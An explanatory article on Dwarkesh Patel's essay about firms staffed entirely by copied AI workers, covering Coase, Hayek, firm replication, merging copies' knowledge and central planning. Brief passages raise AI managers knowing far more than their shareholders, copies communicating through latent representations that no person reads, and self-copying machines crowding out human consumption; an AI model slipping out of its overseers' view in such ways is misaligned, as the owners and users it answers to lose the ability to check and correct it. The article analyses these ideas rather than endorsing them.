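# Dwarkesh Patel's essay on fully automated AI firms

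## Before 2025: why firms stop growing and do not reproduce

*What fully automated firms will look like* is an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about AI firms, which are companies where every worker and manager is an AI system. Patel developed it with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It came out in January 2025, when *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, recommended it. Patel gave the essay a 25% chance of roughly describing how such firms will work.

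Patel writes about what a company could do if it could copy its staff. Two older questions underlie this: why companies stop growing at the size they do, and why a very good company does not produce others that are equally good.

### Why there are firms at all

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate so well without them. In the textbook account of a market, prices direct everything. If a skill earns more in one trade than in another, people move until the gap closes. Coase pointed out that this account doesn't describe what happens inside a firm, where a workman changes departments because someone orders him to, whatever the relative prices.

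Coase's answer was that using a market has costs. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Employment replaces those contracts with a single one, in which a worker agrees to follow an employer's directions, within certain limits, in return for pay. This suits employers who do not yet know what they will want done. A shopkeeper can hire an assistant for a year without listing every task in advance. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding, bargaining with and monitoring the people or companies one deals with.

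Coase offered several reasons why one big firm does not carry out all production. Each extra task may cost more to organise than the last. The person in charge makes more mistakes as the work spreads over more places and kinds of activity. Some inputs may also cost a large firm more, for example because able people would rather run a small business than a department. A firm therefore tends to grow until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise. A hypothetical bakery that spends £400 a month on an outside bookkeeper, including the cost of finding and checking one, should do its books in-house if that would cost £350 but not if it would cost £450. Nobody has to calculate this exactly; Coase expected business people to keep experimenting with controlling a little more or a little less.

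The rule compares two costs, and an invention can lower both, so the rule alone does not show whether the invention will make firms larger or smaller. Coase thought the telephone would tend to make firms larger because it made distant operations easier to run, but he added in a footnote that firms would shrink if it lowered the cost of using markets even more. The same ambiguity affects later arguments about the size of AI firms.

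### Loyalty and knowledge

Some of the cost of running a large organisation comes from delegation. The principal-agent problem is the loss that arises when someone acting for another has different aims or knows more. For example, a mechanic knows whether a car's brakes need replacing and the driver does not, but the garage earns more if it replaces them. Bocconi Fintech Lab's *Agency Theory* quotes Michael Jensen and William Meckling's standard 1976 definition, in which one party (the principal) engages another (the agent) for a service that involves "delegating some decision making authority".

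Every layer of management adds more of these relationships, and shareholders face the same difficulty with the chief executive. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen suggests in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that there may be no better way to pay chief executives than by the share price, since no simple set of measures captures the job. Paying them this way makes some of them rich through luck. Branwen also summarises Coase's whole theory as a principal-agent problem. This is a loose reading, because finding prices and writing contracts would cost something even among people who trusted each other completely.

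The knowledge problem is the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather the scattered knowledge that prices convey. A greengrocer knows at four o'clock that the strawberries will not last until morning, and knows which regular customers will take them at half price. A head office would learn this too late to sell the fruit. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, wanted such decisions left to the person on the spot, with prices supplying what that person needs to know about everyone else. Eli Dourado's summary of the article, also titled *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, retells its example of tin. If somebody finds a valuable new use for tin, its price rises, and other users economise without having to learn why.

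Loyalty does not cure this. The most devoted greengrocer in the world still knows about the strawberries before head office does.

Computing power might help, up to a point. Branwen notes that Soviet mathematicians such as Leonid Kantorovich developed methods of linear optimisation that could in theory match an ideal market, but running a whole economy that way needed far more computation than anyone had. Technology companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables, such as where to send a fleet of cars. This answers the objection that planning takes too much computation, but it does less to answer Hayek's objection, which was about getting the facts to the planner.

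### Why good companies do not breed

Coase's rule limits how large a single firm can grow, but a superb company could still take over the world by making copies of itself, as bacteria do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, explained in 2007 why this does not happen, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He was replying to the claim that scarce resources, plus competitors able to pass on their characteristics, always produce selection pressure. Yudkowsky's response was to ask how much. For the answer he used the Price equation, which George Price devised to describe how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. In words, the change equals the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success (how strongly having more of the trait goes with leaving more offspring), plus a correction for offspring that differ from their parents.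 In symbols:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

For companies, z is a firm's quality, w is the number of offshoots it leaves, W is the average of w, and d is the quality of a firm's offshoots minus its own. E means the average over all parent firms, and ΔZ is the change in average quality. Yudkowsky wrote out only the covariance part and mentioned the correction in passing, but for companies the problem is in the correction.

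For example, suppose four firms have quality scores of 10, 10, 2 and 2, a mean of 6. Each good firm leaves three offshoots and each poor firm leaves one, and the eight offshoots then replace their parents. The covariance between quality and number of offshoots is 4, and the average number of offshoots is 2, so selection adds 4 / 2 = 2 points to mean quality. How much of that gain survives depends on how closely the offshoots resemble their parents.

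| Share of the parent's difference from the mean that offshoots keep | Offshoots of a good firm | Offshoots of a poor firm | Selection | Correction | Next mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 2 | +2 | 0 | 8 |
| Half | 8 | 4 | +2 | −1 | 7 |
| None | 6 | 6 | +2 | −2 | 6 |

Good firms outbreed poor ones three to one in every row, and in the bottom row it makes no difference at all.

By Yudkowsky's account, real companies are near the bottom of that table. Much of a company's character comes from a few key officers, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission." Much of what other staff contribute is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment they cannot fully write down, so a handbook can't pass it on to a new branch. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. This accuracy matters because selection is slow. Yudkowsky gives 768 generations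 for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread, after which another gene that depends on it can arise. When companies pass on their traits poorly, an advantage fades before it can spread. If each generation of offshoots keeps half of its parent's difference from a fixed average, a four-point edge shrinks to a quarter of a point by the great-great-grandchildren.

Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, so the survivors look better than a random sample. Yudkowsky compared this to the night sky, where stars that exploded early are missing. Their absence does not make future stars burn longer, because stars do not pass on their features. He concluded that people design the complicated parts of a company, and that bankruptcy explains only a little of the rest.

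A reader objected in the comments that companies can copy each other's good ideas without reproducing. This seems right up to a point, and it is a gap in the biological analogy. Another commenter replied that very few American manufacturers had adopted the statistical quality control that W. Edwards Deming and others spent decades promoting. Ideas do spread between firms, but adopting a practice is much harder than describing it.

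Branwen points to large and lasting gaps in efficiency between companies as evidence that companies do not evolve. If they did, every firm today would be a hyper-efficient descendant of a single company of fifty years ago. A division that a great company spins off may have none of what made its parent successful, and a firm that it buys goes on much as before. Companies vary and face selection, Branwen writes, "but they don't have replication." It seems to Branwen that, new technology aside, the average company runs little better than it did half a century ago. That is hard to test, since new technology and the management that exploits it tend to arrive together.

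### A fast planner and a slow test

If companies barely evolve, something else has to keep them competent. Branwen describes two levels of learning, and begins with an owner whose only feedback is whether the business goes bankrupt. That single yes or no reflects millions of decisions, so the owner can't tell whether the accountant, the research budget or the choice of city was responsible. Across enough companies, good decisions will be more common among the survivors, but learning this way is very slow and expensive, and it needs the reliable copying that companies lack.

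So managers rely on quicker signals, such as forecasts, sales targets and daily user counts, which form the inner level. These signals can guide thousands of choices a week, but they can be wrong. An app may gain users every day and lose money on each of them. Profit and bankruptcy form the outer level, which is slow and crude but measures what matters. A company can plan internally however it likes, as long as its plans eventually make money.

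Branwen takes the pattern from machine learning, where the gap in speed is easy to measure. PILCO, a program that builds a model of its surroundings and plans with it, can learn to balance a pole in as few as ten attempts, while standard methods without such a model may struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO's calculations become unworkable on problems much harder than the pole, so researchers look for ways to combine quick learning with a reliable check. A 2018 DeepMind project did this with 30 agents that played capture-the-flag in the video game Quake. During each match, the agents learned from points, which came often but could mislead, since a player can score many points while the team loses. Between matches, a second process replaced weak agents with mutated versions of better ones, based only on who had won.

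The last step has no good counterpart in business. Bankruptcy removes failing firms, but nobody can make mutated copies of the successful ones. The outer test is also less strict than the word "bankruptcy" suggests. Branwen concedes that Sears, the American retailer, could take decades to fail, and that big companies often get by on monopoly or friendly regulators. A firm with enough money can follow a bad internal measure for a very long time.

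### Copied workers before the essay

Several writers had already asked what happens once workers can be copied exactly. Most were thinking of brain emulations, which are software models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to do the work those people do.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman noted that people work far better at some hours than at others. An employer could save an emulation at its sharpest, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman guessed that this might multiply output severalfold. He expected larger gains from training, because an employer could put thousands or millions of copies through different courses, test them all, and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. Exact copying reduces the correction term in the Price equation to zero.

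Such a scheme needs workers who accept deletion, and Shulman argued that competition would favour them. He used the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Its managers could test one copy's loyalties exhaustively and then rely on every other copy of the same saved state, replacing each copy after a short time, before experience changed its values. The proposal directly addresses the principal-agent problem. Shulman did not think it was safe, because the same method could staff a perfectly uniform police force, which might lead to a permanent totalitarian state.

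In a reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson granted that copies of one well-trained worker would cooperate more easily, but doubted that this would scale. Once copies adapt to different jobs, he argued, there may be "no easy way to merge their minds", and a single copy that is fairly good at everything may lose to specialists at each task. Keeping values identical across a large system could also be expensive, when property rights and contracts already provide much of the benefit. The point about merging is probably the most serious for Patel's essay, which relies on copies pooling what they learn.

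Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulations, or "ems", in which employers train one em and copy it many times, usually copying whole teams together. Em firms are larger and better managed than today's and have higher market shares, though many firms still compete. Wages fall to near the cost of the hardware. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Hanson wrote that the most skilled ems would be as plentiful as any others, so firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. Hanson also assumed that ems would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. Instead, other kinds of AI have advanced first, and Patel's essay is explicitly about descendants of language models rather than emulated people.

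In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, from August 2024, Patel asked Branwen whether companies would automate from the top or from the bottom. Branwen replied that they would automate from the bottom until one human was left, a "Steve Jobs-type" with a pyramid of AIs underneath. The AIs would bring proposals, and the human would use taste to judge each one good or bad. Branwen expected such companies to beat fully automated ones, whose choices would each look justifiable but fail to add up over the long run. This prediction assumes that AIs stay worse than people at long-term vision. In the essay, Patel instead gave the top job to an AI.

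Patel also asked what selection would act on in a world of AI firms. Branwen guessed that it would be a group about the size of a department, with a programmer, a manager, a secretary, someone for finance and someone for law. Some groups of people work well together, and nobody can say which part of the arrangement is responsible. A company that could make exact copies wouldn't need to know, because it could duplicate the whole group wherever it wanted a new unit, vary the members at random, and keep whichever version did best.

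## January 2025: what the essay argues

Patel published the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, where the *Essays* page dates it 31 January 2025. Patel assumes AIs that can do basically anything a person can, and leaves open when they might arrive. The 25% is therefore an estimate about how firms staffed by such AIs would work, and excludes the chance of anyone building them. It is also a single figure for a long chain of claims, some of which assume far more than others.

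Patel complains that people picture advanced AI as a very smart assistant who works around the clock. Patel thinks the bigger change would come from AI workers being digital, even if none were smarter than a gifted human. Most of the essay's examples concern Google, which later sponsored an animated version, *What will automated firms look like?*, made entirely with its Veo 2 video model.

### One training run, many workers

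Patel begins with the advantages of copying AI workers. A company that wants more engineers like Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of Google's best known, will struggle to hire them because hardly any exist. If it had AI equivalents, it could run a million copies, each with the original's skill, judgment and tacit knowledge. It could also afford to train them far more thoroughly than any person. If giving an AI the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field cost $500 million, that would be absurd for one employee, but it would be only $500 per copy across a million copies.

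In Clearer Thinking's *Human evolution and AI evolution* (2024), a podcast interview about an earlier draft, Patel added that this favours big companies. A firm with millions of AI workers can justify much more training than one with thousands. But a developer that sells the same model to many small clients can spread the cost just as widely. The advantage of size is clearest when the training depends on knowledge a firm keeps private.

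Patel's two collaborators put a number on the benefit in March. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, write T for the computing power spent on training a model and I for inference compute, the computing power spent on running it. They assume that twice as many running copies do twice as much work. They also assume that developers can trade one kind of computing for the other, so that a model with x times less training does the same work if it gets x^c times more inference compute. Their earlier research puts the constant c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Setting x equal to T cuts training to a single unit and multiplies the inference needed by T^c, so output must be proportional to

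I × T^c

A company that doubles its chips can double both I and T, which multiplies its output by 2^(1 + c), or 4 if c is 1 and about 2.8 if c is 0.5. However, the trade between training and inference usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude, more training eventually stops helping with a given task, and prices may fall as output rises. The formula does not require the copies to share what they learn, or even to work for the same firm.

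A company could also copy whole teams. Patel imagines duplicating a group like SpaceX's early staff and setting the copies to work on a thousand projects at once.

Patel expects copying to change management even more than labour. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot personally supervise about 200,000 employees, but an AI version of him could, given enough chips. Copies of it could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, planning every product, reviewing every code change, answering every customer and handling every negotiation.

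According to Patel, this ends the principal-agent problem inside the firm, because no manager would pursue private aims or lack the judgment to see what matters most. Copying alone would not solve the problem. Thirty thousand copies of one manager would agree with each other, at least at first, but if the original cared more about its budget than about profit, the copies would too. Patel also qualifies his claim in a footnote, where he predicts that the problem will get worse between management and shareholders, because the AI managers would suddenly know everything about the company while its owners would know "roughly nothing".

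### Getting the learning back

Copies start out identical, but each one then learns from its own customers and mistakes. Merging combines what the copies have learned in one system. Patel gives this job to mega-Sundar, a central AI chief executive that sends out specialised copies of itself and absorbs what they learn. The human Sundar Pichai sees Google through dashboards, meetings and filtered reports, but mega-Sundar might learn from every customer conversation and every engineering decision, much as Tesla's self-driving software can learn from the records of millions of drivers.

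Patel lists three ways to do it. Copies could write summaries, or they could exchange latent representations, the numbers that carry information inside a neural network before it is turned into words. Someone could also edit mega-Sundar's weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts, to insert a particular insight.

Summaries are the easiest of these to picture, but Patel has since stressed how much they leave out. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, describes a student who tries the saxophone once, having never played, then writes some notes and leaves. The next beginner reads the notes before trying. Patel doubts that AIs that can only pass on notes like these could do whole jobs as well as people.

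Copies of an AI might convey more by exchanging latent representations than by exchanging text. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" and compares the exchange to the way the layers of a single network already interact. However, those layers learned to work together during training, and two copies that have specialised separately may not interpret each other's representations so easily.

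Patel raises another doubt in a footnote, prompted by Meta's work on reasoning without words. A language model normally turns its internal state into a word and reads that word back in before continuing. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, GPT-2, to skip the word and feed its internal state straight back in. They started with fully worked examples, then removed the written steps one at a time, beginning with the first. The model solved more logic puzzles that involve finding a path through a web of statements than a version that reasoned in words. It seemed to keep several possible next steps open at once, while the version that used words often committed to a wrong path early and then invented links to complete it.

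Patel worries that leaders need people to keep things simple. Putting a message into discrete tokens (words or other symbols) forces the sender to compress it, and working out what to leave out can produce insight. Hao and colleagues point out that their training encouraged the model to predict the reasoning that followed, not to compress the steps it replaced. That suits a model still searching for an answer but may be less useful to mega-Sundar, because a chief executive with millions of copies reporting at once needs most of them to have reached a conclusion.

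Patel gives no procedure for editing the weights. The closest existing technique in the essay is speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. This is a fair example of a large model supervising small ones, but the large model doesn't learn from it.

Patel's account of innovation depends heavily on merging. It draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes societies as "collective brains" that are more inventive when information spreads easily among their members. Patel adds that larger populations have produced more ideas in the past. People spend years learning what others already know, whereas an AI firm could have millions of minds and pass everything between them intact. The gain from each extra mind probably shrinks, as Patel acknowledged in a December 2025 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. Patel expected the first thousand AI consultants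 to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand to learn less, and doubted that the millionth would notice much that the other 999,999 had missed.

### What a worker costs

Patel argues that if a company can copy its workers, any role costs only as much as the computing it uses, so rare talent stops being expensive and another Jeff Dean "costs pennies". That may be true of storing another copy, but running it costs more. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Besiroglu gave a rough calculation. An H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, costs about $30,000 and performs about as many operations per second as some estimates give for the human brain. If it could run software as good as the brain's, it might earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year. At that rate, a copy of Dean would be a bargain but would cost far more than pennies. In a 2026 post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel argued that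 computing might become much more expensive and had already begun to. A firm short of chips would still have to choose between running another engineer and running another salesperson.

The costly jobs would be those that benefit most from extra thought, and Patel's main example is the chief executive. He thinks it would be worthwhile for Google to spend $100 billion a year on inference compute for mega-Sundar. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he had imagined paying a billion dollars, or $1,000 an hour, for a million hours of Pichai's thinking, the equivalent of about ten human careers. At that rate, $100 billion would buy about a thousand careers' worth of strategic thinking every year.

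Patel argues that the price is justified because one strategic insight could be worth billions and one overlooked risk could cost tens of billions. But the spending makes sense only while more thinking keeps improving the decision. In Patel's example, mega-Sundar considers buying eBay, simulates how the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, would respond, and then evaluates 1,000 alternative strategies. If its model of the regulator is wrong, the error could affect all 1,000 evaluations.

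Most of mega-Sundar's copies would be smaller and cheaper to run. They would be made by distillation, which means training a smaller or more specialised model to reproduce what a larger one can do. Patel expects distilled copies to differ mainly in their skills, which seem to take up a lot of a model's capacity, and to share most of their facts, which take up very little. According to Patel, Llama-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters (weights), already contained more knowledge about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has. If human-level AI needs more than a trillion parameters, 7 billion is less than 1% of the total, so there is little reason to remove the physics from a plumbing model. Patel compares this to the body, where every cell carries the full genome but uses only a fraction of it.

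Merging looks harder if the copies already share most facts. Apart from the latest news about customers and markets, much of what mega-Sundar then has to collect is skill, which written summaries convey worst. Hanson's doubt about merging emulations that had adapted to different jobs also applies here.

### Firms that can reproduce

Patel calls evolvability the most profound difference between human firms and AI firms. He starts from Branwen's observation in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that companies cannot replicate, and argues that AI firms could. An investor who thinks Elon Musk is unusually good at building hardware companies can't start a hundred of them with a hundred Musks. With an AI version of Musk, the investor could give each of a hundred copies $100 million and a different industry, then use the most successful firm as the template for the next round.

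Patel told Clearer Thinking that many AI firms would probably fail, and that the advantage is being able to test different ideas and replicate whatever works. Exact copies are all the same, so someone would have to introduce variety on purpose. If the copy in batteries succeeds and the copy in fusion fails, the reason may be the industries, so testing several copies in each would give a fairer comparison.

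The essay compares this change to the arrival of eukaryotes, the complex cells that make up plants and animals. Bacteria have stayed simple for about three billion years, while eukaryotes gave rise to organisms with trillions of cooperating cells. The comparison conveys how large a change Patel expects, but it fits the argument awkwardly. Bacteria copy themselves very well, and Branwen used them as the example of the faithful copying that companies can't do. Patel's footnotes give other reasons why bacteria stayed simple. They produce energy at their surface, so their energy supply can't keep up as the cell's volume grows, and competition to multiply quickly keeps their DNA short. Bacteria had faithful copying and selection all along and still did not become complex, so AI firms might also run into some other limit.

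### Takeover

The essay's last step, "Takeover", concerns whether other firms would survive. If a company can create a worker for any task, it seems to have no reason to pay another company's markup. Patel draws on Coase to argue that firms grow as coordinating work inside them becomes cheaper. An AI could coordinate very cheaply with an exact copy of itself by sending it a latent representation, so Patel thinks firms will probably become much larger. But AI, like the telephone in Coase's analysis, could also make outside suppliers cheaper to find and check, and Patel does not weigh that against the savings inside the firm.

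Patel says it is "not inevitable" that one company will own the whole economy. Drawing again on Branwen, he argues that profit and loss must still correct a firm's internal plans, and that a company that grows too large risks drifting away from what its customers want. But he adds that better copying and faster feedback might allow much larger firms to stay efficient. He leaves open how such a firm would plan. Its board might spend $10 billion of inference compute comparing one-year plans, or its departments might compete for money and chips. Patel expects markets to keep selecting whichever arrangements work best.

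This argument is stronger as a case that a single giant firm would be badly run than as a case that no such firm would appear. Profit and loss discipline a company mostly because rivals can take its customers, and a company that has absorbed its rivals faces little of that threat. The argument supports little more than the claim that such a firm is "not inevitable."

Patel gives another reason to expect several firms, also in a footnote. When everyone can copy labour, a skilled workforce no longer protects a company from competitors, but intellectual property and data still do. General Motors could create an engineer as good as any at Tesla, but without stealing it could not get Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving data behind it. Patel had told Clearer Thinking that something like this must explain why AI firms would still trade with each other, and that physical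 property and location would matter more too. Patel had no strong opinion on whether one firm would come to dominate.

### Which claims need more than copying

Some of these claims depend only on faithful copies and enough chips to run them. Others also depend on merging, on AIs that reliably do what the company wants, or on a central AI with very good judgment.

| Claim | What it needs besides faithful copying |
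|---|---|
| Training costs less per worker | Enough demand to keep many copies busy |
| Good teams can work on many projects at once | Projects that suit the same mix of skills |
| Successful firms can multiply and improve | Deliberate variation, and results that reflect merit more than luck |
| Managers stop pursuing their own aims | Reliable obedience that lasts as the copies gain experience |
| The chief executive learns what every copy learns | Merging that carries skill as well as facts |
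| $100 billion a year on strategy is money well spent | Central judgment that keeps improving with more computing |
| Firms become much larger | Coordination costs that fall faster inside firms than between them |

The claim about evolution, which Patel considers the most profound, does not depend on merging or a brilliant mega-Sundar, while the idea of a company run as "the product of a single mind" requires nearly everything in the table.

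On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, the three collaborators agreed that copying was a very large advantage but disagreed about the rest. Erdil stressed obedience. An employer can only choose among existing workers, but a developer can keep training an AI until it has the preferences the developer wants, which might eliminate the principal-agent problem. Patel thought incentives were a smaller problem than bandwidth in a large organisation, since one leader can't pass a coherent vision to everyone or see what they are all doing. Erdil accepted this, but suggested that companies may need a shared vision partly because their employees have different incentives. If so, some of the benefit Patel expects from bandwidth would come from obedience.

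They were cautious about central planning. Erdil guessed that it would probably not be optimal even with such AIs, but added that nobody seemed to have thought the question through in much detail. Besiroglu gave some reasons it might work better than it does now. People interpret what they see on the spot, but an AI firm could collect observations everywhere and interpret them at the centre, using a planning model orders of magnitude larger than the models doing the work. But a much bigger economy would also give the planner more to track. Patel thought that Apple, with its current computers, could probably plan the economy of the ancient city of Uruk, but not the modern world's.

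## 2025 and 2026: would AI firms keep growing, and who would hold the power?

The economist Tyler Cowen recommended the essay on Marginal Revolution, calling it "important throughout" and suggesting that Patel might have absorbed some of Garett Jones's ideas. Jones, also an economist, is known for arguing that people's prosperity depends more on their country's average intelligence than on their own. Patel similarly thinks that AIs' main advantages are collective.

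Several readers who commented on Patel's essay were less enthusiastic. One asked who would buy the output. Replacing an engineer saves Google a salary but also removes a customer, and Google depends on advertisers who need customers. Others replied that a society a thousand times richer could give people money. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a bleaker model by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some mutant machines copy themselves too readily, and if nobody can reliably tell them from the rest, they spread until human consumption falls to zero, even though the economy remains very active.

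Another reader could not see why Sundar Pichai would stay in charge once AIs could do everything else. In his essay, Patel had already given Pichai's job to an AI, so the question applies instead to the directors and shareholders, who by Patel's account would know very little about what their company was doing.

These readers were answering Patel, but most of the researchers who have since written about AI and the size of firms came to the question independently. Several of them wrote for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on the economics of very powerful AI.

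### Cheaper to manage, cheaper to buy

Patel expects AI firms to become very large because exact copies could coordinate cheaply. Under Coase's rule, their size also depends on how the cost of buying from outside changes. Suppose the nth task a firm takes on costs 1 + 0.01n to organise inside, so each task is slightly harder to manage than the last, and buying any task costs 5. The firm adds tasks until the two costs are equal.

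| Case | Cost of the nth task inside | Cost of buying a task | Firm stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 + 0.01n | 5 | 400 tasks |
| AI makes managing cheaper | 1 + 0.001n | 5 | 4,000 tasks |
| AI makes managing and buying cheaper | 1 + 0.001n | 1.5 | 500 tasks |

In the last row, the cost of managing rises ten times more slowly than before, but the firm grows by only a quarter. If the price of buying fell to 1.4, the firm would stay the same size, and at any lower price it would shrink. These numbers are invented, and Patel offers no estimate of the real ones.

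Hadfield, who works on law and computer science, and Koh, an economist, argue that AI could push the economy towards fewer, larger firms. Firms stop growing partly because people communicate slowly and would often prefer not to work, and AIs may have neither limitation. AI agents also produce training data as they work, so a firm that does more work gets better agents, and it can copy each improvement to all of them. Such a firm might spread into other industries. In a model by Koh and two colleagues, firms can merge or split up their capabilities. As keeping different capabilities in one firm becomes cheaper, the model's economy shifts suddenly from many specialists to a few large firms that operate almost everywhere.

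Hadfield and Koh add that large firms don't necessarily have market power, and that market power doesn't necessarily hurt consumers. They also expect AI agents to compare prices and research products for their owners, which would make markets easier to use, as in the table's last row.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect firms in some industries to shrink. They founded Mantix, which builds software for this kind of business, so they have a commercial interest in being right. Their argument starts from the number of connections that software components need. Connecting every pair of 100 components takes 4,950 connections, while connecting each component to a shared protocol, a common format for requests and results, takes 100. With such a protocol, a company could buy small pieces of work from many specialised AI suppliers without negotiating a separate arrangement for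 each combination.

Klein and Wieczorek's argument holds only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of suppliers involved in it. That is plausible if companies can reuse the same tests, but the advantage disappears if every new combination of suppliers needs its own. They limit their prediction to fields where knowledge changes quickly, common standards are feasible and customers can cheaply switch the systems that hold their records. They think firms may well consolidate in other fields, and they accept that AI will make large companies easier to manage too.

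Klein and Wieczorek think outside specialists will win in fast-moving fields because they can spread the cost of keeping up to date across many clients. Patel also argues from spreading costs, but in favour of large firms. The advantage of spreading costs goes to whoever has the most copies at work, which could be a supplier.

Counting connections can also support either a headquarters or a shared standard. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that a central hub needs far fewer links than a network in which everyone deals with everyone else, and they take this as an advantage of headquarters. Klein and Wieczorek put a shared standard in the middle instead. Much depends on who owns the hub, and Klein and Wieczorek say one way their prediction could fail is if a protocol becomes a private gatekeeper.

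Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, raise a problem for Patel's suggestion that intellectual property would keep AI firms distinct. (Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper appeared, though OpenAI did not support the work.) They ask how long an AI would take to uncover a competitor's valuable secrets. If it could do so quickly, a firm would have less to lose by sending work to outsiders, and a good idea would earn little because everyone else would soon have it. A founder with many cheap AI workers would face competitors who had them too. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs are unsure whether start-ups or large companies would benefit first, since start-ups have no old procedures to replace but large companies have better access to computing and to the developers of AI models.

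One of Patel's readers doubted that AI firms would become giant, because computing is expensive. The reader roughly estimated that all the AI computing in the United States in early 2025 could run only tens of millions of AI workers. A firm with a fixed budget can give a project to one agent or split the same computing between two, which finishes the job sooner but adds the work of communicating. Because AIs are fast and work around the clock, the reader expected firms to use one agent. Another reader expected billions of AIs that could coordinate with almost no overhead. The first reader's objection seems fair for early AI firms, but it weakens as more computing becomes available.

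Uniformity carries a risk that the table leaves out. A reader warned that a mistake in one copy would spread everywhere at once, and Hadfield and Koh have a similar worry about copies of one agent working both within and across firms. The copies' errors would not average out. Hadfield and Koh compare this to the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse. A firm run entirely by copies of one manager might do well to keep some outside suppliers even when they cost more.

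### Can the centre know enough?

A firm that absorbed most of its suppliers would be planning something close to an economy. In the April 2025 podcast with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil doubted that such planning would be optimal. But Besiroglu gave a reason to think it might improve, and Erdil added that markets exist partly to give people the right incentives, which AIs may not need. Erdil also warned against considering only the improvements, because the economy would also become more complicated.

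Brynjolfsson and Hitzig formally model when decisions should move to the centre. In one example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. A manager can put in effort that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Ownership matters because everyone bargains over the proceeds afterwards, and a manager who owns the café has something to fall back on if the bargaining fails.

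The model has two main numbers. λ is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters runs both cafés together. α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the effort's value that the manager could get working alone. Let a little extra effort be worth 1 when a manager works with headquarters on a single café. Apart from a portion that is the same either way, the manager's reward for that effort is

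- λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- 1/6 + α/2 if each manager owns one

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certain to be better above this threshold. For example, if a manager could get half the value alone, coordination would have to make the effort more than 2.5 times as valuable to pass it.

All this assumes that headquarters can obtain what the manager knows. If it can't, headquarters can't use a café without its manager, much of the benefit of owning both disappears, and local ownership is always better, as Hayek concluded. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI undermines this conclusion by turning local knowledge into data and model weights, which a company can move anywhere.

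Headquarters also needs enough attention to use what it learns. If it can handle only K of a chain's N cafés at once, and the cafés are alike, the threshold becomes

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.1, λ must exceed about 11 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but only about 1.1 if it can handle all 100. Greater processing power could therefore justify central control even if the cafés had not changed.

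The model favours headquarters in one respect, because managers can deal with headquarters but can't form a partnership with each other, and there are no market prices. It compares two ways of organising a chain and leaves out the market between independent traders that Hayek was defending. On the other hand, the advantage of local ownership comes from motivating the manager, and an AI manager may work just as hard without owning anything, which is Erdil's point about incentives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that AIs might still need control of their own assets when something happens that no contract covers.

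Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to direct each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' market share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This fits the prediction, but retailers can consolidate for many reasons, and they acknowledge that past trends may not continue with more powerful AI. They also expect exceptions when a situation is rare, there is no time to consult the centre (a Mars rover can't wait for instructions from Earth), or the law requires human judgment.

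Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* responds to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig by name, arguing that some economic knowledge does not exist until someone tries something in a market. Sony's surveys found no demand for a portable tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. People came to want it partly because it existed, so no amount of earlier data would have revealed the demand. In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, the economist Heng-Fu Zou similarly distinguishes prediction from discovery and simulated prices from prices that people actually pay.

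I think this is the best objection to the idea that mega-Sundar could simulate its way to a strategy.

This argument has less force against Patel's plan to start a hundred copied firms and see which succeed, because those firms would produce new knowledge by trying things. The Walkman is also a slightly awkward example, since Morita imposed it from the top of a large company, against the company's own research. Sony needed customers who were free to refuse the product, but it didn't need to be small or decentralised.

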